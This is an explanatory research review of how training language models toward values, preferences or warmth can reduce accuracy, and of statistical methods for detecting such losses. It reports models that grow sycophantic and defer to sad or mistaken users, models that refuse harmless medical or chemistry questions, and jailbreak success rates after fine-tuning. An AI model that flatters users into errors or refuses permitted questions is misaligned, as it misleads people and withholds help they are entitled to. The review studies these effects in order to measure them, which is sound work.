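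The researchers also report the standard deviation of the results across values. This limits how bad the worst result can be, because none of 15 results can lie more than about 3.7 standard deviations from their average. For the Mistral base model, training on any one value therefore lowered scores by no more than about 9 points on GSM8K and 12 on TruthfulQA.

TruthfulQA tests both knowledge and values, since a model can score higher by becoming more willing to contradict popular myths, without learning anything new. Training toward honesty raised scores especially for the instruction-tuned models. The TruthfulQA changes also seem to be on a different scale from the changes on the other tests, which suggests they may come from a version of TruthfulQA that compares an answer's wording with reference answers. If so, a change in style could account for some of the difference in scores.

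These small declines came with small gains. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO alone barely changed the post-trained models' values, so serious damage to their arithmetic would be surprising. The runs at $\beta = 0.01$ changed the values much more and could have done more damage. Nie and colleagues also trained far more aggressively, with adapters of rank 256 instead of 4 and a learning rate twenty times as high, which may explain why their models' scores fell more consistently.

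### A ten-point loss from general preferences

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss after general preference training. They fine-tuned base models on ordinary conversations, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback.

They didn't train the whole model in the DPO stage. They copied its bottom layer, set the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and trained only that copy. When the finished model runs, it processes the text along two paths, one with the trained copy and one without. Each path gives every possible next token a score, and the model mixes the two sets of scores:

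$$h = \lambda\, h_{\text{DPO}} + (1 - \lambda)\, h_{\text{SFT}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the result is the original SFT model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the DPO-trained one. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever DPO changed. Scaling the change by $\lambda$ is roughly equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$, which follows from the same algebra that leads to the DPO loss. Setting $\lambda = 2$ therefore approximates a model trained with half the penalty for moving away from the reference.

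Extrapolation can make a wrong answer more likely than the right one, even when DPO alone does not. Suppose the SFT model gives the right digit a probability of 80% and a wrong digit 20%, and DPO makes the two equally likely. At $\lambda = 2$, the right digit's probability falls to 20%.

The table shows how the scores changed with $\lambda$. The Arena-Hard score is the percentage of difficult requests for which a judge model preferred the tested model's response to a fixed competitor's.

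| λ | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.01 | 59.78 | 3.6 | 82.22 | 71.39 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.05 | 59.80 | 14.0 | 77.75 | 70.80 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 60.65 | 59.91 | 24.4 | 72.71 | 70.37 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 | 57.92 | 60.04 | 29.8 | 68.99 | 70.03 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 54.74 | 60.01 | 34.3 | 65.50 | 69.31 | 50.3 |

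Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning "decreases slightly" as alignment improves, which understates the result for Qwen. Between the first row and $\lambda = 1$, Qwen lost 9.5 points on GSM8K, while Llama gained 3.6. Qwen's loss reached 16.7 points in the last row, but that row isn't a trained model, so $\lambda = 1$ is the fair comparison.

Qwen's math accuracy kept falling after its preference score had stopped improving. Going from 0 to 0.5 raised its Arena-Hard score by 22 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 4.5. Going from 1.5 to 2 lowered GSM8K by another 3.5 points and did not improve Arena-Hard. A developer who looked only at the preference score would have had no reason to stop at 0.5.

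TruthfulQA scores rose with $\lambda$ in both models, by 6.8 points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen over the whole range. UltraFeedback rewards honesty and truthfulness, so the increase probably reflects those preferences rather than a gain in knowledge.

Qwen's 9.5-point drop, compared with the drop of one or two points in the survey experiment, doesn't show that general preference training does more harm than targeted training. Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each model and kept the one that performed best. For Qwen this was $\beta = 0.005$, a twentieth of the value in Arora and colleagues' main results, so training could change the model much more. The preference score also changed a lot, and nobody has measured how much harm targeted training does when its effect is equally large.

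Training settings also matter within a single method. When the researchers trained every parameter of the Qwen model and kept $\beta$ the same, raising the learning rate tenfold cut its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.45 to 4.56.

The difference between the two models is harder to explain. Qwen started 25 points ahead on GSM8K, so its score had further to fall. Part of its drop could also come from the scoring, which relies on a program to find the final answer in each response. If preference training made Qwen add a closing remark containing another number, the program could have marked a right answer as wrong.

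### Warmer models make more mistakes

The best evidence that training for an attractive trait can make a model less accurate comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound like a close, supportive friend, and told it to keep the facts unchanged. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

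The researchers tested each model before and after training on open-ended questions with checkable answers. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and medicine (MedQA exam questions, reworded as messages about a relative). GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grading against human annotations.

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so some of these increases were large in relative terms. The average increase was 7.43 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and language models. The odds of a wrong answer rose by a factor of about 1.5, which would raise a 20% error rate to about 28%.

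The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7-point average. The version later published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), gives the same range. That range can fit particular models and conditions, but the average better describes the results on plain questions.

In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the *Nature* article (2026), someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, while a warm model might call coughing an interesting response and start explaining how it could help.

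### What made the errors worse

The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question. In these additions, the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, mentioned the stakes or guessed the wrong answer. The table shows how much warmth training increased errors in several of these conditions.

| Content of the user's message | Additional errors after warmth training, in points |
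|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The 6.8 differs from the 7.43 above because it comes from a different version of the statistical model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Sadness did the most harm of any emotion. This matters for companionship and therapy apps, where users are more likely to be sad and developers have the strongest reason to train for warmth.

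Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible. In the most useful one, they trained Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 70B with the same settings on a cold version of the data, in which the same replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points above the original model's to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model unreliable.

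The cold data also addresses the possibility that GPT-4o introduced factual errors when it made the replies warmer, and that the models learned them. The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most such errors would have ended up in both datasets. The cold-trained models can't replace a control trained on the original replies, however, because a blunt style might reduce errors by making a model less inclined to agree. That control would show whether warmth adds errors, coldness removes them, or both.

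Shorter answers explain very little of the effect. The warm models wrote 734 characters on average, compared with 877 before, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The models also hadn't lost their safety training, since they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the harm to the four larger models.

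Arora and colleagues think this conflicts with their own results. They suggest that their models kept their scores because the preference data was designed to improve question answering, while Ibrahim and colleagues used synthetic replies. That could be part of the reason, but the two studies conflict less than it appears. Both found little change on MMLU and GSM8K in most models. Ibrahim and colleagues found the damage from warmth in open medical and trivia questions and in conversations with mistaken users, none of which Arora and colleagues tested. The models Arora and colleagues trained also became more validating whichever value they were trained toward, so they might have the same problem.

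Ibrahim and colleagues also tested models without warmth training by putting similar instructions for warmth in a system prompt. Errors still rose, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief. The increases were usually smaller and less consistent than after training.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so training that shortens their responses could harm them more than other models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that they became safer but did worse on reasoning problems. Their performance fell more when the training examples were immediate refusals than when the examples included written reasoning.

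In an experiment unrelated to safety or values, Zhu and colleagues showed how much a change of style can reduce a model's accuracy. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which means it had been trained on R1's written reasoning. They trained an added layer on short worked solutions with the long reasoning removed. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average response shrank from about 10,600 tokens to 620, and accuracy fell from 52% to 11%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, accuracy fell from 88% to 70%.

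Shorter reasoning does no harm if the training also rewards correct answers. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version to imitate, and slightly exaggerate, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. After this training, the version used 37% fewer tokens and solved 41% of the AIME problems, up from 30%. The danger is therefore greatest when the training examples are short and unrelated to reasoning, such as one-line refusals or single-digit survey answers.

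The studies of value training provide little evidence about this risk. Their hardest mathematics test was GSM8K, whose problems take only a few steps, so a model could lose most of its ability to reason through long problems and still score well.

### Why a model does worse

An active adapter can lower a model's scores without erasing what the model knows. Zhu and colleagues froze all of Qwen's original layers, so setting $\lambda$ back to 0 restores all 9.5 points that the model lost. Removing any adapter likewise recovers the original model. Researchers often describe the alignment tax as forgetting, in which training overwrites the model's knowledge. That can happen when training changes every parameter, and it may have contributed to the lower benchmark scores in *Alignment Pretraining*.

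Qwen's MT-Bench score for second replies fell from 7.01 at $\lambda = 0$ to 5.58 at $\lambda = 2$, while its score for first replies rose. In one test, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces. The user then asked it to list the car colours from last to first, and it listed fashionable car colours instead. It gave the right order when the request included "according to the above passage", so it could still solve the problem but had stopped connecting the second question with the first.

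The researchers blame the preference data, which contained only single exchanges. As evidence, they gave a Qwen model an extra pass through the multi-turn conversations before DPO, and it scored 7.06 on second replies at $\lambda = 2$.

Refusals can also lower a model's score without any loss of knowledge. If value training makes a model decline harmless questions about medicine or chemistry, its score on those subjects will fall. Refusals can't explain the warmth result, because Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted a refusal as correct.

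Deference to the user explains part of the warmth result. Errors rose most when the user was sad or mistaken, and least when the user admired the model, which gave it less reason to defer. Some of the plain questions also contain a premise the model can agree with. When the researchers asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, a warm Llama 70B said it was glad the user had asked and that many of them sometimes do.

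But warm models also made more mistakes on trivia and medical questions, most of which contain no false premise and no opinion to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned a link between warmth and inaccuracy before the warmth training began. People often soften the truth to be kind, and human judges may have rewarded warm answers over accurate ones. Training a model to sound warm could then also make it less accurate. If that is right, rewriting the training replies more carefully would not solve the problem, because the model would still associate warmth with inaccuracy.

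## How can one test for lost ability?

A developer can test whether training toward a value has weakened a model by comparing it with a control that had the same training without the value. Both models should answer the same questions, and the developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. If the trained model scores lower, the developer has to check whether it can no longer solve the problems or has only changed how it answers.

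### Choosing the models to compare

| Compare the value-trained model with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The original model | The total change that users will experience |
| A baseline-tuned control | The part that comes from the value, not from fine-tuning in general |
| A model with general preference training and the same on-target gain | Which approach costs more ability for the same change in the value |

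For SFT, the control keeps the model's original answers, as in the survey experiment by Nie and colleagues. DPO has no original answers to restore, so the nearest equivalent is to train on the same pairs with the preferred response picked at random.

The developer can match the on-target gain by choosing among copies saved during general preference training. Mixing the next-token scores of the models before and after training, as Zhu and colleagues did, allows a finer match, but running two separate models roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. A mixture isn't quite the same as a model with less training, so a saved copy is better evidence if its gain is close enough. Any difference in training algorithm will also affect the result.

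Before testing any trained model, the developer should find out how much the results vary by chance. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and checked that the measurements detected the change. A developer testing for lost ability could run a similar check on a deliberately damaged copy of the model, such as one trained at far too high a learning rate. If the tests can't detect that damage, a good result on them is little evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

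Some of this variation remains even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that rounding errors can change a model's answers when the hardware, software or batch of requests changes. They cite accuracy differences of up to 9% in reasoning models from this cause alone. All the models should therefore run on the same system with the same settings.

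### Choosing the tests

MMLU and GSM8K are weak evidence by themselves in 2026. They missed most of the damage from warmth training, and GSM8K's short problems reveal little about long reasoning. Both tests are also at least five years old, so newer models may have seen some of the questions in training and could recall the answers even if their reasoning has weakened.

The original model should score well above guessing and well below 100% on a useful test, so that its score has room to fall. The test also needs enough questions. The table gives the smallest loss that each of several tests could rule out, calculated with a formula explained below. The calculation uses disagreement rates from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which compared compressed models with their originals question by question.

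| Test | What it covers | Questions | Smallest loss it can rule out, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge, four options | 14,042 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions, up to ten options | 12,032 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 448 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 1.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 1.7 |
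| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 541 | 2.4 |

These are typical figures for compressed models, and value training may change more answers or fewer. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from only five comparisons.

MMLU-Pro is a good replacement for MMLU when testing models of about 8 billion parameters. GPQA questions have four options, so a small model that scores near 25% is guessing, and the test can't show whether it has lost ability. MATH suits models that answer without long reasoning. It may be too easy for reasoning models, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments scored 85% on a 500-problem selection from it. The same model solved 30% of the 2025 AIME problems. However, AIME has 30 problems a year, so the standard error for one attempt at each is about 8 points. A developer can reduce this error by combining several years and sampling several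 answers to each problem.

Code needs a separate test, because a single wrong character can break a program. HumanEval, a common benchmark, has only 164 Python problems, so a score of 84% has a standard error of about 3 points. LiveCodeBench is a better choice because its problems are dated, so a developer can use only those published after the model's training data ends.

Long tasks can reveal losses too small to detect with single questions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 dependent steps without an error in about 61% of attempts. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. Suitable tasks for a small model include using a short program's tests to fix it, or answering questions about a long document over many turns.

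Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, the developer groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If a model averages 90% confidence on a group of answers and 75% of them are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Training for modesty or warmth could change this gap without changing accuracy.

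The questions Ibrahim and colleagues used to test warm models are a good starting point for testing open-ended answers. They used 500 questions from each set except the disinformation set, which has only 125.

### How large a drop could be chance?

If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is 0.38 percentage points for a score of 72% on MMLU and 0.89 points for a score of 88% on GSM8K. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, so the interval estimates the score the model would get on the whole pool.

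Comparing two models by their total scores wastes information, because both tend to find the same questions hard. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the control answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the value-trained model answers correctly. The change in score and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{c - b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b + c}{n} - \hat{\delta}^2\right)}$$

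The table shows how much pairing helps if the models disagree on 14% of MMLU questions and 7.7% of GSM8K questions, the typical rates Singh found.

| Standard error, in points | MMLU at 72% | GSM8K at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Difference between two models, unpaired | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| Difference between two models, paired | 0.32 | 0.76 |

In the survey experiment, Qwen3 8B lost an average of 1.42 points on MMLU and 1.33 on GSM8K. If a single model had those losses, its MMLU drop would be 2.6 standard errors without pairing and 4.5 with it. Its GSM8K drop would be 1.0 standard errors without pairing and 1.7 with it, so that loss would remain doubtful either way.

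Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the paired test. If training has done no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model. The probability of 15 or more losses in 20 disagreements is then about 2%. Their code works with LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

A paired test needs the result for every question, matched between models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results per condition but no way to match them by question, which left only three overall averages per condition to compare. Saving a question number with each answer makes the matching possible.

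If a test has six versions of each question, the answers to those versions aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes the standard error too small. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. He also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. It is better to sample several answers for each question at the normal temperature and average them.

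None of these formulas covers variation between training runs. Singh compared two compression methods and found that changing only the random sample of text used to set them up reversed their ranking in five of eight cases. If a developer trains one value model and one control, a small difference between them could also depend on the random seed. Training each model at least three times with different seeds would show how much the results vary.

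### Showing that any loss is small

A test may show "no significant drop" only because it had too few questions. Suppose a model loses 1 point on a test and the standard error is 2 points. The drop isn't significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 4 points.

A non-inferiority test addresses this problem. The developer sets a limit $m$ on the acceptable loss before seeing any results, then checks whether the data rule out a loss that large. With a 5% risk of error, the condition is

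$$\hat{\delta} - 1.645 \times \text{SE} > -m$$

If the models disagree on a fraction $p_d$ of questions and there is truly no loss, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

This gives 2,164 questions for a 2-point limit on MMLU. Halving the limit to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,656. GSM8K has enough questions for its typical disagreement rate, which requires 1,184, but a quarter of Singh's comparisons had disagreement rates that would require at least 3,068.

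Singh presents this formula as a way to show equivalence, meaning that the difference is below the limit in both directions. But showing equivalence requires the result to pass a test on each side, which lowers the chance of success from 80% to about 60%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 39% more questions. The formula is correct for testing losses alone.

The limit on acceptable loss should depend on how much the loss would matter to users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set its limit at 2 points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 questions could detect. This is practical, but it doesn't show that a 2-point loss is harmless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the limit to a concrete requirement. For example, a medical service might accept a loss of 3 points in mathematics but only half a point on questions about drug doses.

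A detectable loss can still be acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the two languages for four models, but all four differences were below 5 points and within the study's limit of 10. That limit would be far too loose for testing lost ability, because the 9.5 points that Qwen lost in mathematics after general preference training would fall within it.

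Choosing the limit after seeing the results defeats its purpose. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a 7-point limit at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known, and labelled that analysis exploratory. If a result does not meet the limit, the developer can still report the smallest limit that the data support, as *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) does.

Running many tests increases the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, a model that has lost no ability has about a 30% chance of showing a significant drop on at least one. Holm's correction, which *evalci* (2026) includes in a free Python library, keeps this overall risk at 5%. A developer who requires the model to pass every non-inferiority test doesn't need the correction for that decision, because each added test makes approval harder.

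### Has the model lost the ability or changed its behaviour?

Developers should check answer extraction first, because rerunning it requires no new model outputs. Singh changed only the rule a scoring program used to find the final answer in a model's output, and the GSM8K score rose from 23% to 57% on the same text. The developer should score every output with both a strict rule and a flexible one. If the score drops only under the strict rule, training has probably changed the format of the model's answers. Reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong will usually confirm this.

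For multiple-choice questions, the developer can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A model that declines to answer, or obscures its choice with a long, friendly reply, may still assign the highest probability to the right option. In that case, its knowledge is intact even though the score for its written answers has fallen.

Tests for lost ability should report correct, wrong and refused answers separately. Suppose a model used to answer 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly and now answers 70 correctly and refuses 15. Scoring only the 85 questions it attempted gives 82%, which looks like an improvement, but the model may have refused the questions it found hardest. For refused multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options can help show whether it still has the ability.

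Few-shot prompting puts several solved problems before the question. If these examples remove most of the drop in score, the model can still do the task but no longer does it without them. The control must get the same examples, because they may raise its score too. A drop that remains is harder to interpret, since better examples might have removed it.

Reasoning before answering can also hide changes. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and then asked it questions about self-interest and oversight. When the model reasoned first, its answers hardly changed, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan measured behaviour, not ability, but reasoning could similarly compensate for weaker recall. If users can switch reasoning on or off, a developer should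 test both settings.

Finally, the developer should repeat the factual questions with emotional or opinionated users, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Users' false beliefs increased errors in the original models too, so the effect of training is the difference between the control's increase and the value-trained model's. If a mistaken user raises the control's error rate from 20% to 30% and the value-trained model's from 22% to 40%, the increases are 10 and 18 points, and training accounts for the 8-point difference. Because the same question appears in both versions, the two answers should be treated as a pair when calculating statistical uncertainty.

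### What a steering test suite adds

With activation steering, as with training, a stronger effect on the target often comes with more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a test suite that measures both effects at a range of steering strengths. The researchers used it on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

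The targets are 500 concepts, such as a topic that the response should mention. GPT-4o mini scores how clearly each response expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures track side effects:

- **Language and ability:** fluency, relevance to the instruction, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MMLU, MATH and IFEval.
- **Safety and reliability:** TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, unsafe responses to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones.

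For each measure $j$, the researchers subtract the steered model's score $x_j(\alpha)$ at strength $\alpha$ from the unsteered score $x_j(0)$ on the same prompts. They divide by the range of the scale, $s_j$, and reverse the sign for measures where lower is better. The average over all eleven is the composite side effect:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

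A composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range. Plotting the composite against concept expression gives a curve for each method, so readers can compare side effects at the same level of concept expression. The researchers also recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. Their main comparison held in over 99% of these sets when the weights were drawn evenly, and in 89% to 92% when a few measures dominated.

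The curve is the part most worth copying for trained models. Copies saved during training, or models trained at different values of $\beta$, can replace steering strengths, and a value score can replace concept expression. The suite includes SFT and low-rank adapters, but it tests each at only one strength, and it covers SFT for only 20 concepts. It also includes a steering direction made from randomly relabelled examples, a control that resembles baseline tuning.

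The composite is a poor test for lost ability. If MMLU fell from 72% to 50% and nothing else changed, $D$ would be only 0.02, and fewer unsafe responses could cancel out even that. A developer should therefore plot each ability separately.

The suite also needs more tests, since it uses only the easiest level of MATH and doesn't test code, calibration or long tasks. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of concepts but not for variation between training runs. The suite also tests steering with prompts in other languages, a check that would be useful after value training. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering the 2-billion-parameter model usually kept its intended effect but harmed relevance and fluency more than in English.

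### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer uses SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter model toward empathy and also trains a baseline-tuned control. Before testing, the developer decides to reject the model unless every test rules out a loss of 2 points or more relative to the control.

Empathy appears in 40% of the original model's responses, 41% of the control's and 60% of the empathy model's. The developer also trains a copy on general preferences with DPO and keeps the saved version that reaches 60%.

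| Test (invented results) | Questions | Only control right | Only empathy model right | Change, in points | Lower limit, in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12,000 | 390 | 310 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics, strict format | 5,000 | 300 | 170 | −2.6 | −3.3 | Below 0.001 |
| Mathematics, final answer only | 5,000 | 190 | 170 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 541 | 22 | 19 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 0.38 |
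| Medical questions | 2,000 | 100 | 92 | −0.4 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| Medical questions, mistaken user | 2,000 | 240 | 100 | −7.0 | −8.5 | Below 0.001 |

For mathematics in the strict format, the change is (170 − 300) / 5,000, or −2.6 points. The models' scores differ on 470 questions (9.4%), so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.094 - 0.026^2)/5000}$, or 0.43 points. The lower limit is −2.6 − 1.645 × 0.43 = −3.3, so the model fails. When the developer counts only the final answer, the lower limit is −1.0 and the model passes, so training has mostly changed how it presents its solutions.

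The model trained for empathy scored 0.7 points below the control on the knowledge test. This loss is real, but the data rule out a loss of 2 points. The control scored 0.8 points below the original model on the same test, so users would see a total drop of 1.5 points, about half of which did not come from the empathy training.

Instruction following shows no significant drop, but the model fails this test because a loss of up to 2.5 points remains plausible. At this rate of disagreement, about 1,170 prompts would give the model an 80% chance of passing if its true loss is zero. The developer has to write more prompts before deciding.

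The result with mistaken users is the most serious. When the developer tells both models to correct any mistake the user makes, the gap between them shrinks from 7.0 points to 1.2, so the empathy model can still produce most of the answers. But real users won't add that instruction, so the model will fail when they use it.

For the same gain in empathy, the general preference model scores 2.1 points below the control when users are mistaken and 3.0 points below it in mathematics, even when only the final answer is graded. It also fails, but for a different reason. A developer building a mathematics tutor might still prefer the empathy model. For a health service, the developer adds conversations in which a kind reply corrects the user, trains the empathy model again, and tests it on medical questions that were not used to find the problem.

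## What keeps the side effects small?

Most remedies limit how far training can move a model, so they tend to reduce the intended improvement along with the side effects. A penalty for answering unrelated prompts differently from the original model has the best supporting evidence of any change to the training itself. If a model already follows instructions, its developer can often use a prompt instead of training, because a prompt usually disturbs other behaviour less than activation steering does for the same effect. Few of the experiments behind these conclusions trained models toward values such as honesty or security, and most used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

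### Limiting how far training moves the model

A developer can include the values that should stay the same in the training data, as Nie and colleagues did with baseline survey ratings. The other values then moved much less than the target, but measuring how much the baseline ratings contributed would take a second dataset without them. The equivalent for a chatbot is to train on the original model's answers to prompts where the target value doesn't matter, alongside the new answers.

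A low-rank adapter limits the form of the change. A rank-4 correction can alter a layer's output along only four directions, though it can move the output far along each. Yang and colleagues tested both adapters and full SFT on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in SteerScope, their test suite for steering. Both methods made responses express a chosen concept about equally strongly, with gains of 1.08 for adapters and 1.17 for SFT on a scale from 0 to 2. Relevance to the user's instruction, on the same scale, fell by 0.30 with adapters and 0.68 with SFT. The SFT figures cover only 13 concepts and the adapter figures 50, so part of the gap may come from the choice of concepts.

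Averaging weights takes place after training. If $\theta_0$ holds the original parameters and $\theta_1$ the trained ones, the averaged model has parameters

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

A developer can limit side effects by averaging the model's weights from before and after training, with $\lambda$ setting how much of the change to keep. With an adapter, this is the same as multiplying the correction by $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that simple averaging balanced alignment against lost ability better than the other methods they tried after RLHF. Averaging takes almost no compute and produces a single model. The developer still has to test each value of $\lambda$, because half of the change may bring much less than half of the gain.

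### Six training objectives compared

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with six objectives, using rank-16 adapters throughout. The training data covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. None of it concerned values, so the experiment measures what harmless training changes by accident. Besides SFT and DPO, the researchers used four objectives:

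- **KL regularisation** adds a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model.
- **ORPO** adds a term to SFT that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model connects such behaviour with the request.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt and uses the same label when the model runs.

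The penalty in KL regularisation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. If the original gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. (The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away. This is almost certainly a slip.)

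The researchers then tested the models with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and with questions about the Dark Triad traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on mathematics. The jailbreak figures are averages over all amounts of training.

| Objective | Successful jailbreaks, % | Drift toward Dark Triad answers after long training |
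|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | Strongest |
| DPO | 9.1 | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | Some |
| ORPO | 6.8 | None significant |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 | None significant |

ORPO and KL regularisation kept the personality answers stable at every amount of training. The researchers also credit both with limiting jailbreaks, but the averages in the table support that only for ORPO. KL regularisation has the highest average, although averaging over all amounts of training could hide a late advantage. On the other three datasets, the six objectives were within two points of one another, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

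ORPO's stability came with weaker mathematics performance. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, and 8.7% of jailbreaks worked on it. The model with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%, and 9.3% of jailbreaks worked on it. The ORPO model may have changed less elsewhere partly because it learned less.

The methods differed in their training data as well as their objectives. The rejected responses for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, which gave both methods safety information that SFT lacked. This can't fully explain ORPO's result, because DPO had the same information and still drifted. But the DPO loss in the paper omits the reference model, which normally keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the code matches the formula, the experiment provides little evidence about standard DPO.

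The KL result is also a little surprising because the penalty was so weak. With a coefficient of 0.001, the divergence of 0.51 in the example would add only about 0.0005 to the loss, whereas a token with a probability of 50% has an SFT loss of 0.69. Repeating the runs with larger coefficients would show whether the penalty was responsible.

The same experiment gives some support for stopping early. Personality drift became clear only between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens. Value training often uses more than that. For example, 5,000 conversations of 300 tokens each contain 1.5 million tokens. The threshold will depend on the learning rate and the data, so a developer can't assume the same one applies. A safer method is to save copies of the model throughout training and release the earliest one with enough of the target value. Most stance shifts from WildChat came early in SFT, so an early copy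 might keep most of the gain.

### Why a little alignment data was not enough

Mixing general data into the training protects the abilities that data covers. InstructGPT's training, for example, mixed in pretraining text. Good behaviour is harder to protect this way because a few hundred examples can't cover every situation in which a model might misbehave.

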